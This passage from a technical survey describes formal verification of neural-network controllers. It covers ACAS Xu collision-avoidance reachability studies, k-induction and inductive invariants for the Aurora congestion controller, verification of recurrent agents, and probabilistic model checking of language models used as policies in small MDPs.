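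The analysis used 198,764 initial cells. The own aircraft flew at 700 feet per second and the intruder at 600, and the intruder was first detected 8,000 feet away. When a proof failed, the program split the cell into eight smaller ones and tried again, up to two times. After about 12 days on a machine with 24 processor cores, it had proved 90.3% of the initial states safe.

The remaining 9.7% stayed undecided and may contain real collisions, or only collisions that the boxes added. The share proved safe was lowest, at around 75%, where the intruder approached from the front left or front right. Some of the undecided states may never arise in use, because the full system issues advisories beyond 60,000 feet and could have turned the aircraft away earlier.

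### Backward from a collision

In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) started from the collisions and worked backward in time. The system is safe if no chain of earlier states connects a collision to a possible start of an encounter. They covered the full range of speeds, up to 1,200 feet per second for each aircraft.

Working backward through a neural network is hard because it requires finding all the inputs that lead to a given output. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) give this as one reason most research has gone into forward analysis. Bak and Tran avoid the problem by quantizing the state, or rounding it, before it enters the network. They began with steps of 500 feet for position, 100 feet per second for speed and 1.5 degrees for heading. All states that round to the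 same values get the same advisory, so one run of the network is enough for all of them. This method needs no neural network verifier and works for networks of any size, with any type of layer.

They divided the collision states into 1,267,200 parts, according to position, speeds, heading, last advisory and whether the aircraft are changing altitude relative to each other. For each part, the program repeats these steps:

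1. Calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier, given the advisory that was in force. With a fixed turn rate, the movement is a linear map of positions and velocities, which the program can reverse exactly.
2. List all the rounded states that this earlier set touches.
3. For each of the five advisories that could have come before, run the matching network on every rounded state in the list. Keep those for which it issues the advisory assumed in step 1.
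4. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart in one of the remaining states, stop, because an encounter can begin there and end in a collision.
5. Otherwise, cut away the parts of the set where the network would have issued a different advisory, and continue backward from the rest. If nothing is left, this branch cannot come from a real encounter.

The grid also has cells, but the program uses them only to split the set and never enlarges the set to fill them. Bak and Tran therefore describe the calculation as exact for the quantized system, and errors do not accumulate from step to step.

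The original system does not round its inputs, so a collision found in the quantized system may not occur in the original. The program checks this by replaying the collision with the original networks. If the collision does not occur, the program halves the rounding step for position, speed or heading, taking each in turn, and repeats the analysis. Bak and Tran prove that this process ends either with a collision in the original system or with a proof that the quantized system is safe, which does not guarantee that the original is safe.

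For the full range of speeds, the analysis needed no refinement. The first, coarse pass usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the original networks also produced collisions from the same starting states.

In one case, an intruder comes from beyond the system's range. The system orders a turn as soon as the intruder is in range, but the aircraft is too slow to get out of the way. In another, an intruder approaches from behind while the aircraft is already moving away from the intruder's path. The system turns the aircraft back into that path, causing a collision that would not otherwise have happened. In a third, the system switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn a few seconds before the collision. At that moment the direction to the intruder jumps from −180 to 180 degrees, which are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range.

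### What the collisions are worth as evidence

Bak and Tran made the task as easy as possible for the system. The intruder flies straight at constant speed, the own aircraft keeps its speed and follows every advisory immediately and exactly, and the sensors make no errors. These assumptions strengthen a counterexample, because a model that also allowed evasive intruders, slow reactions and sensor noise would still contain the same collisions. Earlier simulations with sensor noise had found a collision probability of about 1 in 10,000, but they could not show whether the noise or the system caused the collisions.

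Collisions were rare in random simulations that Bak and Tran ran under their own assumptions. About one run in 88,000 ended in a collision when the aircraft were at the same altitude, and about one in 21 million when they were changing altitude relative to each other. The simulations also missed whole types of collision. In 150 million runs at the same altitude, no collision involved an own aircraft flying faster than 452 feet per second, but the backward analysis found one at 882 feet per second.

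The networks come from an early prototype, and the results leave open whether the lookup tables would have avoided the same collisions.

Many of the collisions involved a slow own aircraft, so Bak and Tran tried to prove that the system was safe at higher speeds. They succeeded for speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, using finer rounding. For speeds between 950 and 1,000, they found collisions in the quantized system and, after several refinements, a collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

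The favorable assumptions weaken the proof for fast aircraft, because it does not cover intruders that turn or pilots who hesitate. The proof also applies only to a system that rounds its inputs, and it rules out collisions only at whole seconds. Two aircraft each flying at 1,200 feet per second can get 2,400 feet closer between checks, while the collision zone is 1,000 feet across.

| Study | Cells | Proved safe | Run time | Left undecided |
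|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer, HorizontalCAS | 74.1 million | All, for fixed speeds and exact turn rates | 227 CPU-hours for the network queries | Looser turn rates, equal speeds, sensor errors |
| Clavière and colleagues, ACAS Xu at equal altitude | 198,764 initial cells | 90.3% | About 12 days | 9.7% of initial states |
| Bak and Tran, ACAS Xu at all speeds | 1,267,200 collision cells | Disproved | Usually under a minute | How many cells lead to collisions |
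| Bak and Tran, own aircraft at 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s | 3.7 million collision cells | All, with rounded inputs | 32 minutes | The networks without rounding |

Bak and Tran also analyzed the ACAS Xu networks at the two speeds that Julian and Kochenderfer had used, though the run times are hard to compare. They proved the quantized system safe in 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, which is at most about two CPU-hours. Much of the time saved comes from running the networks instead of verifying them, and from looking only at states that could lead to a collision.

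### Exact windows of several steps

A program can also calculate several steps exactly before it simplifies the set of states. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023), in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*, compare this with full unrolling, which they call one-shot verification. Their recursive method uses windows of s steps, where s is much smaller than T. With h for the transition function and π for the policy, the states reachable at time t are all the x_t for which:

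- x_{t−s} lies in the box R_{t−s} left by the previous window
- x_{k+1} = h(x_k, π(x_k)) for every step k from t − s to t − 1

The program encloses these states in a new box R_t and passes only the box to the next window. Each query contains s copies of the policy, and the program simplifies the set T/s times instead of T times. If s equals T, the method is the same as full unrolling. If s is 1, it discards the history after every decision, as the cell methods do.

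A rotating square shows how a longer window can reduce error. If an upright square turns by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around it has sides 1.41 times as long. If we draw a new box after every turn and rotate that box in the next turn, the sides are 16 times as long after eight turns, although the square itself is back where it started. With windows of two turns, we draw a box only after each 90-degree rotation, so it fits the square exactly and adds no error. In real systems the error rarely disappears completely, but a longer window preserves relationships between variables that a box would lose.

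Chang and colleagues tested both methods on two standard control tasks: MountainCar, in which an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, and CartPole, in which a cart has to balance a pole. They also converted each network into a decision tree that chooses the same action in every state, and verified both the network and the tree.

With the one-shot method, a MountainCar network with a single hidden unit took more than 60,000 seconds for horizons beyond 38 steps. The equivalent tree reached 64 steps before it passed the same limit. For CartPole, no controller finished within 60,000 seconds beyond 10 steps. The recursive method ran with horizons of 200 steps for MountainCar and 25 for CartPole, using windows of only one or two steps. It was up to 21 times as fast with trees as with networks for MountainCar, and up to twice as fast for CartPole.

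These running times do not measure how much precision the boxes lose, and Chang and colleagues warn that the reachable sets can become much too large. Long windows would also require large encodings for ACAS Xu because the previous advisory selects the network. After the first decision, an encoding may need all five networks for the current τ, so a three-second window could contain 11 networks with 3,300 ReLUs in total.

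### Newer closed-loop results

ACAS Xu now has two sets of test problems that include aircraft movement. In *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification*, Sheikhi and Bak (2023) propose properties, provide simulation code, and report results from randomly generated cases. *Evaluation of Neural Network Verification Methods for Air-to-Air Collision Avoidance* adds ten properties for an intruder at the same altitude.

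The annual competition for controlled systems does not use either set. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) covers four tools and 12 problems. The only problem related to ACAS Xu is VerticalCAS, with a small set of initial states. One tool, CORA, does not support systems that switch between networks, so its developers wrote a separate algorithm for this problem.

Accumulated error remains a problem for current tools. In a spacecraft docking problem with a horizon of 40 seconds, CORA's simulated runs looked stable, but its reachable set "explodes over time" and CORA returned "unknown". Training can make a policy much easier to verify. A navigation problem in the same competition came with two controllers, one trained to be robust to uncertainty about the state. CORA verified the robust controller in 2.3 seconds but needed 412 seconds and repeated splitting for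 the other.

Akinwande and colleagues combine forward and backward analysis for systems with nonlinear movement. When the environment can respond in several ways, they distinguish states that may lead to a given set of states from those that must. To prove safety, a program has to rule out every initial state that may lead to a collision. To prove that the system reaches its goal, it has to show that every initial state must lead there.

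Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, use policies designed to choose a single action for each cell. This gives the advantage that Bak and Tran got by rounding, but here the program verifies the same policy that runs. The repair method, ReachECO, calculates forward until a box can reach an unsafe state, then looks for a different action that avoids it. If no action at that step works, it goes back one step and tries again, because the mistake may have happened earlier, as with the cart's fourth push. It changes the policy only in the affected cells. Kresse and colleagues repaired controllers for cruise control, spacecraft docking and a car this way, but did not try the method on ACAS Xu.

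## Congestion controllers and agents with memory: unrolling, induction and invariants

A proof by trace enumeration covers a fixed number of decisions, but many controllers run indefinitely. A congestion controller keeps adjusting the speed of an internet connection for as long as the connection lasts, so a useful guarantee has to hold at every adjustment. A solver can sometimes prove such a guarantee with a query about only a few decisions, as long as the query covers those decisions whenever they occur.

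### Aurora and its two kinds of property

Aurora, which Nathan Jay and colleagues introduced in 2019, is a neural network for congestion control. It decides how fast a computer should send data so that the network does not overload. After each change of the sending rate, the sender measures three quantities:

- the latency gradient, which shows how fast the packets' delay is rising or falling
- the latency ratio, which is the average delay divided by the smallest delay so far
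- the sending ratio, which is the rate at which data leave the sender divided by the rate at which they arrive

Aurora takes the last ten measurements as input, 30 numbers in total. It has one hidden layer of 48 ReLUs and a single output. A positive output raises the sending rate, a negative one lowers it, and zero leaves it unchanged.

*Verifying Learning-Augmented Systems* (Eliyahu, Kazak and colleagues, 2021) introduced whiRL, a tool for checking Aurora and two other learned network systems. It was good at finding violations but could rarely prove anything about long runs. *Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) extended it to whiRL 2.0, which can prove properties over unlimited time.

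In their model, a state consists of the ten most recent measurements and Aurora's output. After each decision, a new measurement replaces the oldest. The new measurement can take any values that the property permits, so the model needs no equations for the network between sender and receiver. A program could not list the traces of this system, because Aurora's output and the measurements are real numbers. Any state can be the initial state, because a congestion controller should recover from any situation.

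A safety property requires that something bad never happens. For example, Aurora does not lower the rate at the next decision if the last ten measurements were excellent. "Excellent" means a latency gradient between −ε and ε, a latency ratio between 1 and 1 + ε, and a sending ratio of exactly 1, where ε is a small tolerance. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that Aurora eventually raises the rate if conditions stay excellent. No finite trace can violate a liveness property, because the good event might still come later.

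The first version of whiRL used bounded model checking, which encodes k copies of the network, one per decision, and uses a solver to search for a path that starts in an initial state and violates the property within k steps. This is the same unrolling as in the naive encoding of the scheduler. Because the windows overlap, five windows of ten measurements contain only 14 different measurements, so the query has 42 input numbers instead of 150. If the solver finds no path, the property holds for k steps but could still be violated later.

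### From k steps to unlimited time

k-induction adds a query that can start anywhere. For a safety property P, it consists of two parts:

- **Base case:** no path from an initial state violates P in its first k states.
- **Inductive step:** no path of k + 1 states, starting from any state at all, satisfies P in the first k states and violates it in the last.

If both parts hold, P holds forever. If a run did violate P, at least k states would come before the first violation, by the base case. The k states directly before it would all satisfy P, so together with the violating state they would form a path that the inductive step rules out.

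The inductive step can fail even though the property is true. Zhou and Tripakis (2023), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Based Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems*, give the example of a counter that starts at 0, goes up by one at each step, and returns to 0 after 3. The property is that the counter never reaches 10, which is true. But the inductive step with k = 1 fails, because 9 satisfies the property and the next number is 10. The query doesn't exclude 9, although the counter never gets there. With k = 2 the solver finds the path 8, 9, 10, and with k = 6 it finds the path from 4 to 10. The step first succeeds at k = 7, because a longer path would have to go from 3 to 4, and the counter goes from 3 to 0.

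To prove in the same way that the counter never reaches 1,000, we would need k = 997. If a neural network controlled the counter, the query would contain hundreds of copies of the network. Sometimes no k is large enough. For example, if the counter could also stay at 9, there would be paths of any length that remain at 9 and then move to 10. Requiring all states on the path to be different would fix this example, but a system with real-valued states can keep moving by tiny amounts without repeating a state.

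An inductive invariant solves the problem by excluding such unreachable states from the start. It is a set of states that meets three conditions:

- It contains every initial state.
- Every transition from a state in the set leads to a state in the set.
- It contains no unsafe state.

For the counter, the numbers from 0 to 3 form an inductive invariant. Checking it takes one transition, whether we want to rule out the counter reaching 10 or 1,000. Two earlier proofs also relied on inductive invariants. The frozen lake proof used the seven safe cells, and the HorizontalCAS proof used the set of reachable cells once it had stopped growing.

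For liveness properties, whiRL 2.0 looks for k consecutive states without a good one:

T(x₁, x₂) ∧ … ∧ T(xₖ₋₁, xₖ) ∧ ¬good(x₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬good(xₖ)

Here T(x, y) means that state y can follow state x. If the query has no solution, any k consecutive states in a run include at least one good state. The tool alternates between this kind of query and bounded model checking, starting with k = 1 and increasing k whenever neither gives an answer.

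### What whiRL 2.0 proved

Amir and colleagues used a six-core desktop computer. The table includes one result for Pensieve, a network that chooses the resolution of streamed video.

| System | Property | Result | k | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Excellent conditions: eventually raises the rate | Proved | 2 | A few seconds |
| Aurora | Poor conditions: eventually lowers the rate | Proved | 5 | About 4.5 hours |
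| Aurora | Poor conditions: lowers the rate at the next decision | Violated | 1 | Not given |
| Pensieve | Slow downloads: does not choose the highest resolution | Proved | 1 | About 20 minutes |

The first proof means that Aurora raises its rate at least once in every two decisions while conditions stay excellent, and the second means that it lowers its rate at least once in every five decisions while conditions stay poor. The five copies of Aurora in the second query have only 240 ReLUs in total, so unrolling can be slow even for a tiny network.

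"Poor conditions" here means that the sending ratio is at least 2 but the delays are as low as in excellent conditions. This describes networks with small buffers, which drop excess packets instead of queuing them. The proof does not cover networks with large buffers, where congestion shows up as delay.

The violation in the table comes from Amir and colleagues' October 2021 slides. The corresponding property for excellent conditions is false too, since Aurora can lower its rate when nothing is wrong. One copy of the network is enough to decide such questions because every state can be an initial state, so any bad state is a violation.

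Even if Aurora is proven to raise its rate eventually, it may still alternate between small increases and large cuts, so the possible size of the cuts matters. Amir and colleagues find a limit on it by bisection. Their program checks whether the output can fall to some negative value c in excellent conditions. If it can, the program tries a lower value, and if not, a higher one. If the output is known never to fall to −10, ten halvings locate the limit to within 0.01. The search takes a few seconds. They call the result an invariant, although it is a bound on single decisions and can be established without checking any transitions.

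A similar search finds the range of sending ratios for which Aurora always lowers its rate when delays are low. Amir and colleagues ran it on several copies of Aurora that they had trained on the same data to a similar average reward, and found that the copies could fail in different situations. In some copies, wrong decisions occurred only when the highest past sending ratio was at least twice the lowest. In others, the errors depended on the absolute size of the ratios.

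*Verification and Interpretation-Driven Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (Yang, Zheng and Chen, 2024) presents Reinfier, a general tool with this kind of search built in. An engineer writes a property with a free parameter, and Reinfier looks for the value at which the verdict changes from proved to refuted. In one example, the output should be above 0. At first Reinfier can prove only that it is above −5, and after the policy is trained further, that it is above −2. The property still fails, but the engineer can see that the policy is getting safer.

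The formal property for Pensieve makes the strong simplifying assumption that all eight past pieces of video took the same time to download, so the proof does not apply to a connection whose speed fluctuates. Each piece is four seconds long, and the queries cover download times from 4 to 15 seconds in steps of 0.1 seconds.

Amir and colleagues also checked DeepRM, another learned scheduler for computing clusters. They left the inputs for processor and memory use free, so that one query covered every level of use. Within seconds, whiRL 2.0 proved that if the queue holds five identical jobs, DeepRM always ranks starting the second job above waiting, even if the cluster has no free resources. Earlier work had found single cases in which DeepRM failed to wait, and the proof shows that those cases were not isolated.

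### Checking an invariant in two halves

Checking an inductive invariant involves only one transition, so it needs only one copy of the network. But the transition includes both the network and the environment, and few tools handle both well. Zhou and Tripakis found that network verifiers could not express even simple movement such as x′ = x + 0.1a, which combines the network's input x with its output a. Z3, a general logic solver, can express it but becomes very slow as the network grows.

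They therefore split the check with a bridge condition, a statement about the state s and the network's output a:

- **Network half:** if s is in the invariant and a = f(s), then Bridge(s, a) holds.
- **Environment half:** if Bridge(s, a) holds and s′ can follow from s and a, then s′ is in the invariant.

Together, the two halves show that no transition leaves the invariant. A network verifier checks the first half, and Z3 checks the second without being given the network.

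The bridge has to link outputs to states. Suppose a network controls the counter. A negative output adds one, and any other output resets the counter to 0. The network outputs −1 for 0, 1 and 2, and 1 for 3. The bridge "a is −1 or 1" is true but too weak, because it also allows the output −1 at 3, which would lead to 4. The bridge "s is 0, 1 or 2 and a is −1, or s is 3 and a is 1" works. Like the incomplete encoding of the scheduler, the weak bridge can combine a state with an action that the policy takes only in other states.

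The algorithm of Zhou and Tripakis builds the bridge automatically. It starts with the whole candidate invariant as one box and proceeds as follows:

1. Compute a range for the network's outputs on the box by bound propagation.
2. Ask Z3 whether every move from the box with outputs in this range stays inside the candidate. If so, add the box and its range to the bridge.
3. If every such move leaves the candidate, stop, because the candidate is not inductive.
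4. Otherwise, halve the box in each dimension and repeat the steps for the smaller boxes.

Zhou and Tripakis tested the method on a point that moves in a plane. The network takes the coordinates x and y and outputs a and b, and the next position is (x + 0.1a, y + 0.1b). The point must stay within a rectangle, and the candidate invariant is a slightly smaller rectangle inside it. In a second version, an unpredictable factor between 0.5 and 1 scales each move. The networks have two layers of 32 to 1,024 units each. The times below are in seconds, with a limit of one hour.

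| Units per layer | Full moves, Z3 alone | Full moves, with bridge | Shortened moves, Z3 alone | Shortened moves, with bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 52 | 0.73 | 40 | 0.83 |
| 48 | 410 | 0.52 | 3,002 | 0.42 |
| 56 | 1,204 | 0.42 | over 3,600 | 0.46 |
| 128 | over 3,600 | 2.21 | over 3,600 | 1.43 |
| 1,024 | over 3,600 | 1.94 | over 3,600 | 5.23 |

With a bridge, the time depends more on the number of splits than on the size of the network. The slowest case took 5.23 seconds, with 102 splits and 409 boxes. For one network, with 128 units per layer and full moves, the algorithm showed that the candidate invariant is not inductive. A different invariant might still prove that the point cannot leave the safe rectangle.

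Zhou and Tripakis also ran two tools that calculate reachable sets over a limited time span. One of them, NNV, covered 50 steps with the largest network in a few seconds when the moves had their full length. In some other cases, both tools failed because their sets grew too large. An inductive invariant avoids this growth because each check covers only one step.

The method still needs someone to propose the invariant. A rectangle was enough in this example, which had only two state variables. Halving a box in every dimension produces four boxes in two dimensions but 1,024 in ten, and the algorithm can keep splitting forever. If the certificate is learned from data, someone still has to verify it, because it is itself a neural network, as Marzari and colleagues point out about the related barrier and Lyapunov functions.

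### Agents with memory

Aurora needs no memory of its own because its last ten measurements are all inputs. A recurrent network instead has a hidden state, a list of numbers that it updates at each step and uses at the next. Hosseini and colleagues write this as

(aₜ, hₜ₊₁) = r(oₜ, hₜ)

where o is the observation, a the action and h the hidden state. The agent can react differently to the same observation, depending on what came before. A verifier therefore has to track the environment and the hidden state together. The methods for ACAS Xu could merge histories that led to the same position and previous advisory, but here the hidden states would have to match as well.

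*Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems* (Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues, 2019) unrolls the recurrent network into a feedforward one. For the n-th decision, the encoding contains a network that processes all n observations from the beginning, so eight decisions require 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 copies of the recurrent step.

An agent with 16 hidden units that tries to keep a pendulum upright was tested over up to eight steps. Small choices in the encoding greatly affected its size and running time. One version multiplied all observations by their weights at the start and carried the results forward. The other carried the raw observations, which have only two numbers each, until the network needed them. At eight steps, the second version had 4,970 variables instead of 11,130 and took about 0.7 seconds instead of 240 to 693 seconds.

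Recursive MILP avoids the repeated copies by keeping the hidden state as a set of variables, so each decision continues from the hidden state of the previous one. The encoding needs one copy of the recurrent step per decision and remains exact. The proof-transfer encoding of the scheduler saves work in a similar way.

Bound propagation through time is the faster but less precise alternative. It computes a range for every environment variable and hidden unit after the first step, uses these ranges to compute the next ones, and so on. Hosseini and colleagues show with a small network where this loses information. Two inputs x₁ and x₂ can take any values between 0 and 1 at each step, and the memory z starts at 0:

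- y₁ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
- y₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- zₜ = ReLU(y₁ − y₂ + zₜ₋₁)

y₁ is never larger than y₂, because both depend on the same inputs, so z stays at 0. Bound propagation ignores this connection and uses only the ranges, 0 to 1 for y₁ and 0 to 2 for y₂, which allows y₁ − y₂ to be as large as 1. Its upper bound on z is therefore 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three. If the property requires z to be at most 2, bound propagation proves it for two steps but not for three. Recursive MILP keeps the connection and proves the property.

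The ranges are still useful to the exact method. They show that x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so y₂ always equals x₁ + x₂ and needs no binary switch. Hosseini and colleagues call this use of the ranges adaptive splitting. Their tool first tries bound propagation alone and, if that fails, runs recursive MILP with the remaining switches.

The comparison of the methods uses Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft that has to land in unpredictable wind. The agent has two recurrent layers of 32 units each, and the property limits the craft's tilt after a given number of steps. The table shows the range of times, in seconds, for three tilt limits.

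| Steps | Unrolling (2019) | Recursive MILP | Combined method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 195–211 | 12.5–19.6 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 7,972–8,649 | 78–84 | 50–56 |
| 10 | over 10,000 | 1,392–2,241 | 396–553 |

At two steps, bound propagation settled every case without MILP. At five steps, the combined method was about 150 to 170 times as fast as the 2019 approach. Hosseini and colleagues say it was around an order of magnitude faster than recursive MILP alone for longer horizons, but by their own timings, it was only about 3.5 to 4 times as fast at ten steps.

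### Memory and unlimited time

To refute a property such as "the pendulum eventually stands upright", a program must find an endless path on which the pendulum never stands upright. A lasso is a finite description of such a path. It reaches some state and later returns to exactly the same state, including the agent's hidden state, without the pendulum ever standing upright, so the system can repeat the loop forever. The search must be exact, because over-approximated ranges can overlap even if no state repeats.

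The algorithm that Hosseini and colleagues print for this search can report a lasso that does not exist. It compares the set of states possible at step t with the sets for earlier steps, and reports a lasso if two sets overlap. But different paths may reach the shared state at the two steps. Suppose a counter starts at either 0 or 1 and goes up by one until it reaches 3. It can be at 1 at the start and also after one step, so the sets overlap, yet no path returns to 1 and every path reaches 3. A correct search has to require that a single path visits the state twice. Recursive MILP already has separate variables for each step, so this requirement is easy to add, and the software may well include it.

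To check that a property always holds, Hosseini and colleagues look for an inductive invariant from two directions. One search starts with the initial states and adds their successors until no new states appear. The other starts with every conceivable state and applies the transition repeatedly, which removes states that no long path can reach. If all the remaining states and the first few steps from the initial states are safe, the property always holds. For the counter that returns to 0 after 3, seven rounds remove the numbers from 4 to 10, the same seven as in k-induction.

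In the CartPole task, the property limits the pole's angle and the cart's distance from the center. An agent with two recurrent layers of 16 units satisfied the property for unlimited time at all four angle limits, and each proof took 5 to 12 seconds. An agent with a single layer of 16 units violated it at all four limits within the first two steps. The pendulum was much harder to check, and bound propagation alone settled none of the cases. With a search depth of up to 20 steps, the checks took 32 to 183 seconds for an agent with 10 units and 2,156 to 6,903 seconds for one with 20. For an agent with two layers of 10 units, three of the four checks reached the 10,000-second limit. All these results apply to piecewise-linear approximations of the real equations of motion.

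Hosseini and colleagues prove that no method can settle every property of recurrent agents over unlimited time. They also object to the earlier Turing machine proof of undecidability for agents without memory. That proof builds a function with sudden jumps out of ReLUs, which is impossible because ReLUs are continuous.

### What a list of traces still offers

Enumeration suits Decima because its choices change the structure of the problem. Each query follows one sequence of stages, so the verifier encodes only the job graphs that arise in that sequence. A single unrolled query would leave the choices open and would have to encode every graph that could result. With three stages to choose from at each decision, up to 81 sequences lead to the fifth decision. Unrolling suits Aurora because its network never changes and it has infinitely many possible outputs and measurements.

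A complete enumeration also lists everything the policy can do up to the horizon, and an engineer can later use the list to check other properties of the same decisions. Induction and invariants deal with one property at a time, and their failures are harder to interpret. A failed inductive step may come from a path that the system can never take, like the step from 9 to 10 in the counter. Enumeration always settles whether the property holds up to the horizon, given a complete encoding and enough time.

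Some properties, such as strategy-proofness, would gain nothing from an unlimited horizon. Any reasonable scheduler eventually starts every job, so the claim that it never starts the liar's job would be false even for honest reports. Strategy-proofness therefore makes sense only until an honest report would get the job started. Locality, however, requires the scheduler to stay with a job throughout the schedule. An invariant would be more useful for locality than a longer horizon, but it would have to describe job graphs of many shapes at once.

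## Language models as policies: enumerating a finite environment

Most of the policies so far required a solver because each query had to cover infinitely many inputs. In an environment with finitely many states, each state is a single point, so a program can find the policy's action there by running the policy. This was already possible for the nine cells of the frozen lake. *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applies this method to language models, which are far too large for an exact encoding.

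### From a state to an action

The environment model is a Markov decision process (MDP). It lists the states and actions, and for each state and action it gives the probability of every possible next state. The model for the slippery grid, by contrast, listed the possible next states without probabilities. The policy has three parts:

π(s) = O(f(I(s)))

The function I turns the state s into a prompt, the language model f answers it, and the parser O reads an action from the answer. For a frozen lake with 16 cells, the prompt contains the positions of the holes and the goal, a note that the agent may slip, the agent's current position, and a request for the name of an action.

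If the answer contains no valid action, the parser picks a default action or reports an error. The default is part of the policy, so a proof covers the language model and the parser together.

The program then builds a model of everything that can happen under this policy:

1. Start with the initial state.
2. Turn the state into a prompt, run the language model and parse its answer.
3. Add every state that this action can lead to, with its probability.
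4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each new state, except where the outcome is already clear, such as in a hole.
5. When no new states appear, pass the result to Storm, a model checker for probabilistic systems.

The result is a Markov chain, in which every state has fixed probabilities for the next state and no choices remain. Properties use probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which adds probabilities to statements about paths. For example, P≤0.1(F water) means that the probability of ever falling into the water is at most 0.1. Storm can check this bound or calculate the probability.

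The program queries the policy only once per state, which is correct only if the policy would choose the same action on every visit. An agent with memory might choose differently. Language models also normally pick each token (a word or part of a word) at random from a distribution, so one answer shows only one of the possible actions. Gross and colleagues therefore use policies without memory and fix the random seed so that the same prompt always produces the same answer. The result of the check may not hold for another seed.

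Under these conditions, merging histories loses no precision. Unlike a cell in the ACAS Xu analysis, a state here is a single point, so all histories that lead to it have the same possible futures.

### A worked example

This example uses the nine-cell lake again, with holes in cells 3 and 7 and the goal in cell 9. Each of the three possible moves has a probability of one third, and the run ends in a hole or at the goal. The policy in the earlier table never falls into a hole. A language model gives the same answers, except that in cell 2 it answers "down" instead of "left", so the agent can slip from there into cell 3.

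The program needs six prompts, for cells 1, 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8. Let p_i be the probability of eventually falling into a hole from cell i. Then p₃ = 1 and p₉ = 0, and every other value is the average over the three possible next cells:

- p₁ = (p₁ + p₂ + p₄) / 3
- p₂ = (p₁ + p₃ + p₅) / 3
- p₄ = (p₁ + p₄ + p₅) / 3
- p₅ = (p₂ + p₆ + p₈) / 3
- p₆ = (p₅ + p₆ + p₉) / 3
- p₈ = (p₅ + p₈ + p₉) / 3

The solution is p₁ = 0.5, p₂ = 0.6, p₄ = 0.4, p₅ = 0.3 and p₆ = p₈ = 0.15. Changing one answer raises the risk from 0 to 0.5. A model without probabilities would show only that some path leads into a hole.

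The six equations give the risk with no limit on the number of moves. To find the risk within a fixed number of moves, the program can apply them repeatedly, because the risk within k moves is the average of the next cells' risks within k − 1 moves. From cell 1, the risk is 1/9 within two moves and 4/27 within three. Listing traces of ten moves instead could mean following up to 59,049 sequences.

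### Small language models on three tasks

Gross and colleagues tested five small open models on a single computer and compared them with policies trained by deep Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning. Each entry in the table gives the probability of the bad event, followed by the number of reachable states and the total time.

| Policy | Taxi runs out of fuel | Agent falls into the water | Trader goes bankrupt |
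|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6 states, 34 s) | 0.98 (17 states, 15,276 s) | No result after 5 hours |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11 states, 13 s) | 0.97 (17 states, 13 s) | 0.15 (691 states, 678 s) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11 states, 7 s) | 0.96 (17 states, 3 s) | 0 (48 states, 10 s) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11 states, 21 s) | 0.96 (17 states, 14 s) | 0 (94 states, 133 s) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11 states, 5 s) | 0 (4 states, 0.5 s) | 0 (48 states, 8 s) |
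| Reinforcement learning | 0 (252 states, 5 s) | 0.18 (14 states, under 1 s) | 0 (130 states, under 1 s) |

Running the language models took most of the time. Llama needed about one second per state in the stock market environment. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, needed about 15 minutes per state in the lake environment.

Mistral's perfect result on the lake is misleading. Its chain has four states and ten transitions, the same as a policy that always answers "up" would produce. Such an agent slides back and forth along the top row, which has no holes, and never reaches the goal. The policy trained by reinforcement learning falls into a hole with probability 0.18, but this is about the minimum risk for an agent that maximizes its chance of reaching the goal. *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (Gross, 2026) reports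 that no policy reaches the goal with a probability above 0.822.

The other two tasks have similar loopholes. A trader who never buys anything cannot go bankrupt. The taxi prompt gives the language model only the goal of not running out of fuel and doesn't mention passengers, whereas the reinforcement learning policy was rewarded for transporting them. DeepSeek-R1 also gave two invalid answers in a chain of only six states, so its success with the taxi depended partly on the parser's default action. A fairer test would require the agent to reach its goal without the bad event happening first, a requirement that PCTL can express.

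Larger models have since done much better in a related test. Gross gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro the code of the environment and had them write all the weights of a small neural network as numbers, which Storm then checked. In all 18 runs on the lake, a taxi task and the stock market, the first network that the program accepted achieved the highest possible probability of success without any feedback from Storm, though some runs needed more than one attempt to get a network accepted. The poor results of 2025 were therefore probably due more to small models and short prompts than to a general weakness of language models.

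### What the exact result covers

Storm's result is exact, up to a small numerical error, for one combination of language model, seed, prompt, parser and MDP. It does not cover states outside the chain. For example, all six of Gross's taxi networks completed two jobs with probability 1. When Gross checked them on three jobs, four completed all three with probability 1, but the other two never completed the third. The two tasks are identical until the second job is done, so these two networks failed in states that the first check did not cover.

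Good decisions in most states do not guarantee a good sequence of decisions either. In one run, the taxi had to complete two jobs without ever carrying a passenger with less than four units of fuel. The first network chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of the states, yet it met the requirement with probability 1. The language model then edited the weights to correct the wrong decisions, which raised the share of optimal actions to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. One round of feedback from Storm was enough to repair the network.

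In *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, Gross and Spieker (2026) use model checking to grade language models' answers about individual states, such as which action is best. A reasoning model passed 85% of the tests. They caution that a model can pass the best-action tests and still fail to reach the goal when it acts as the policy.

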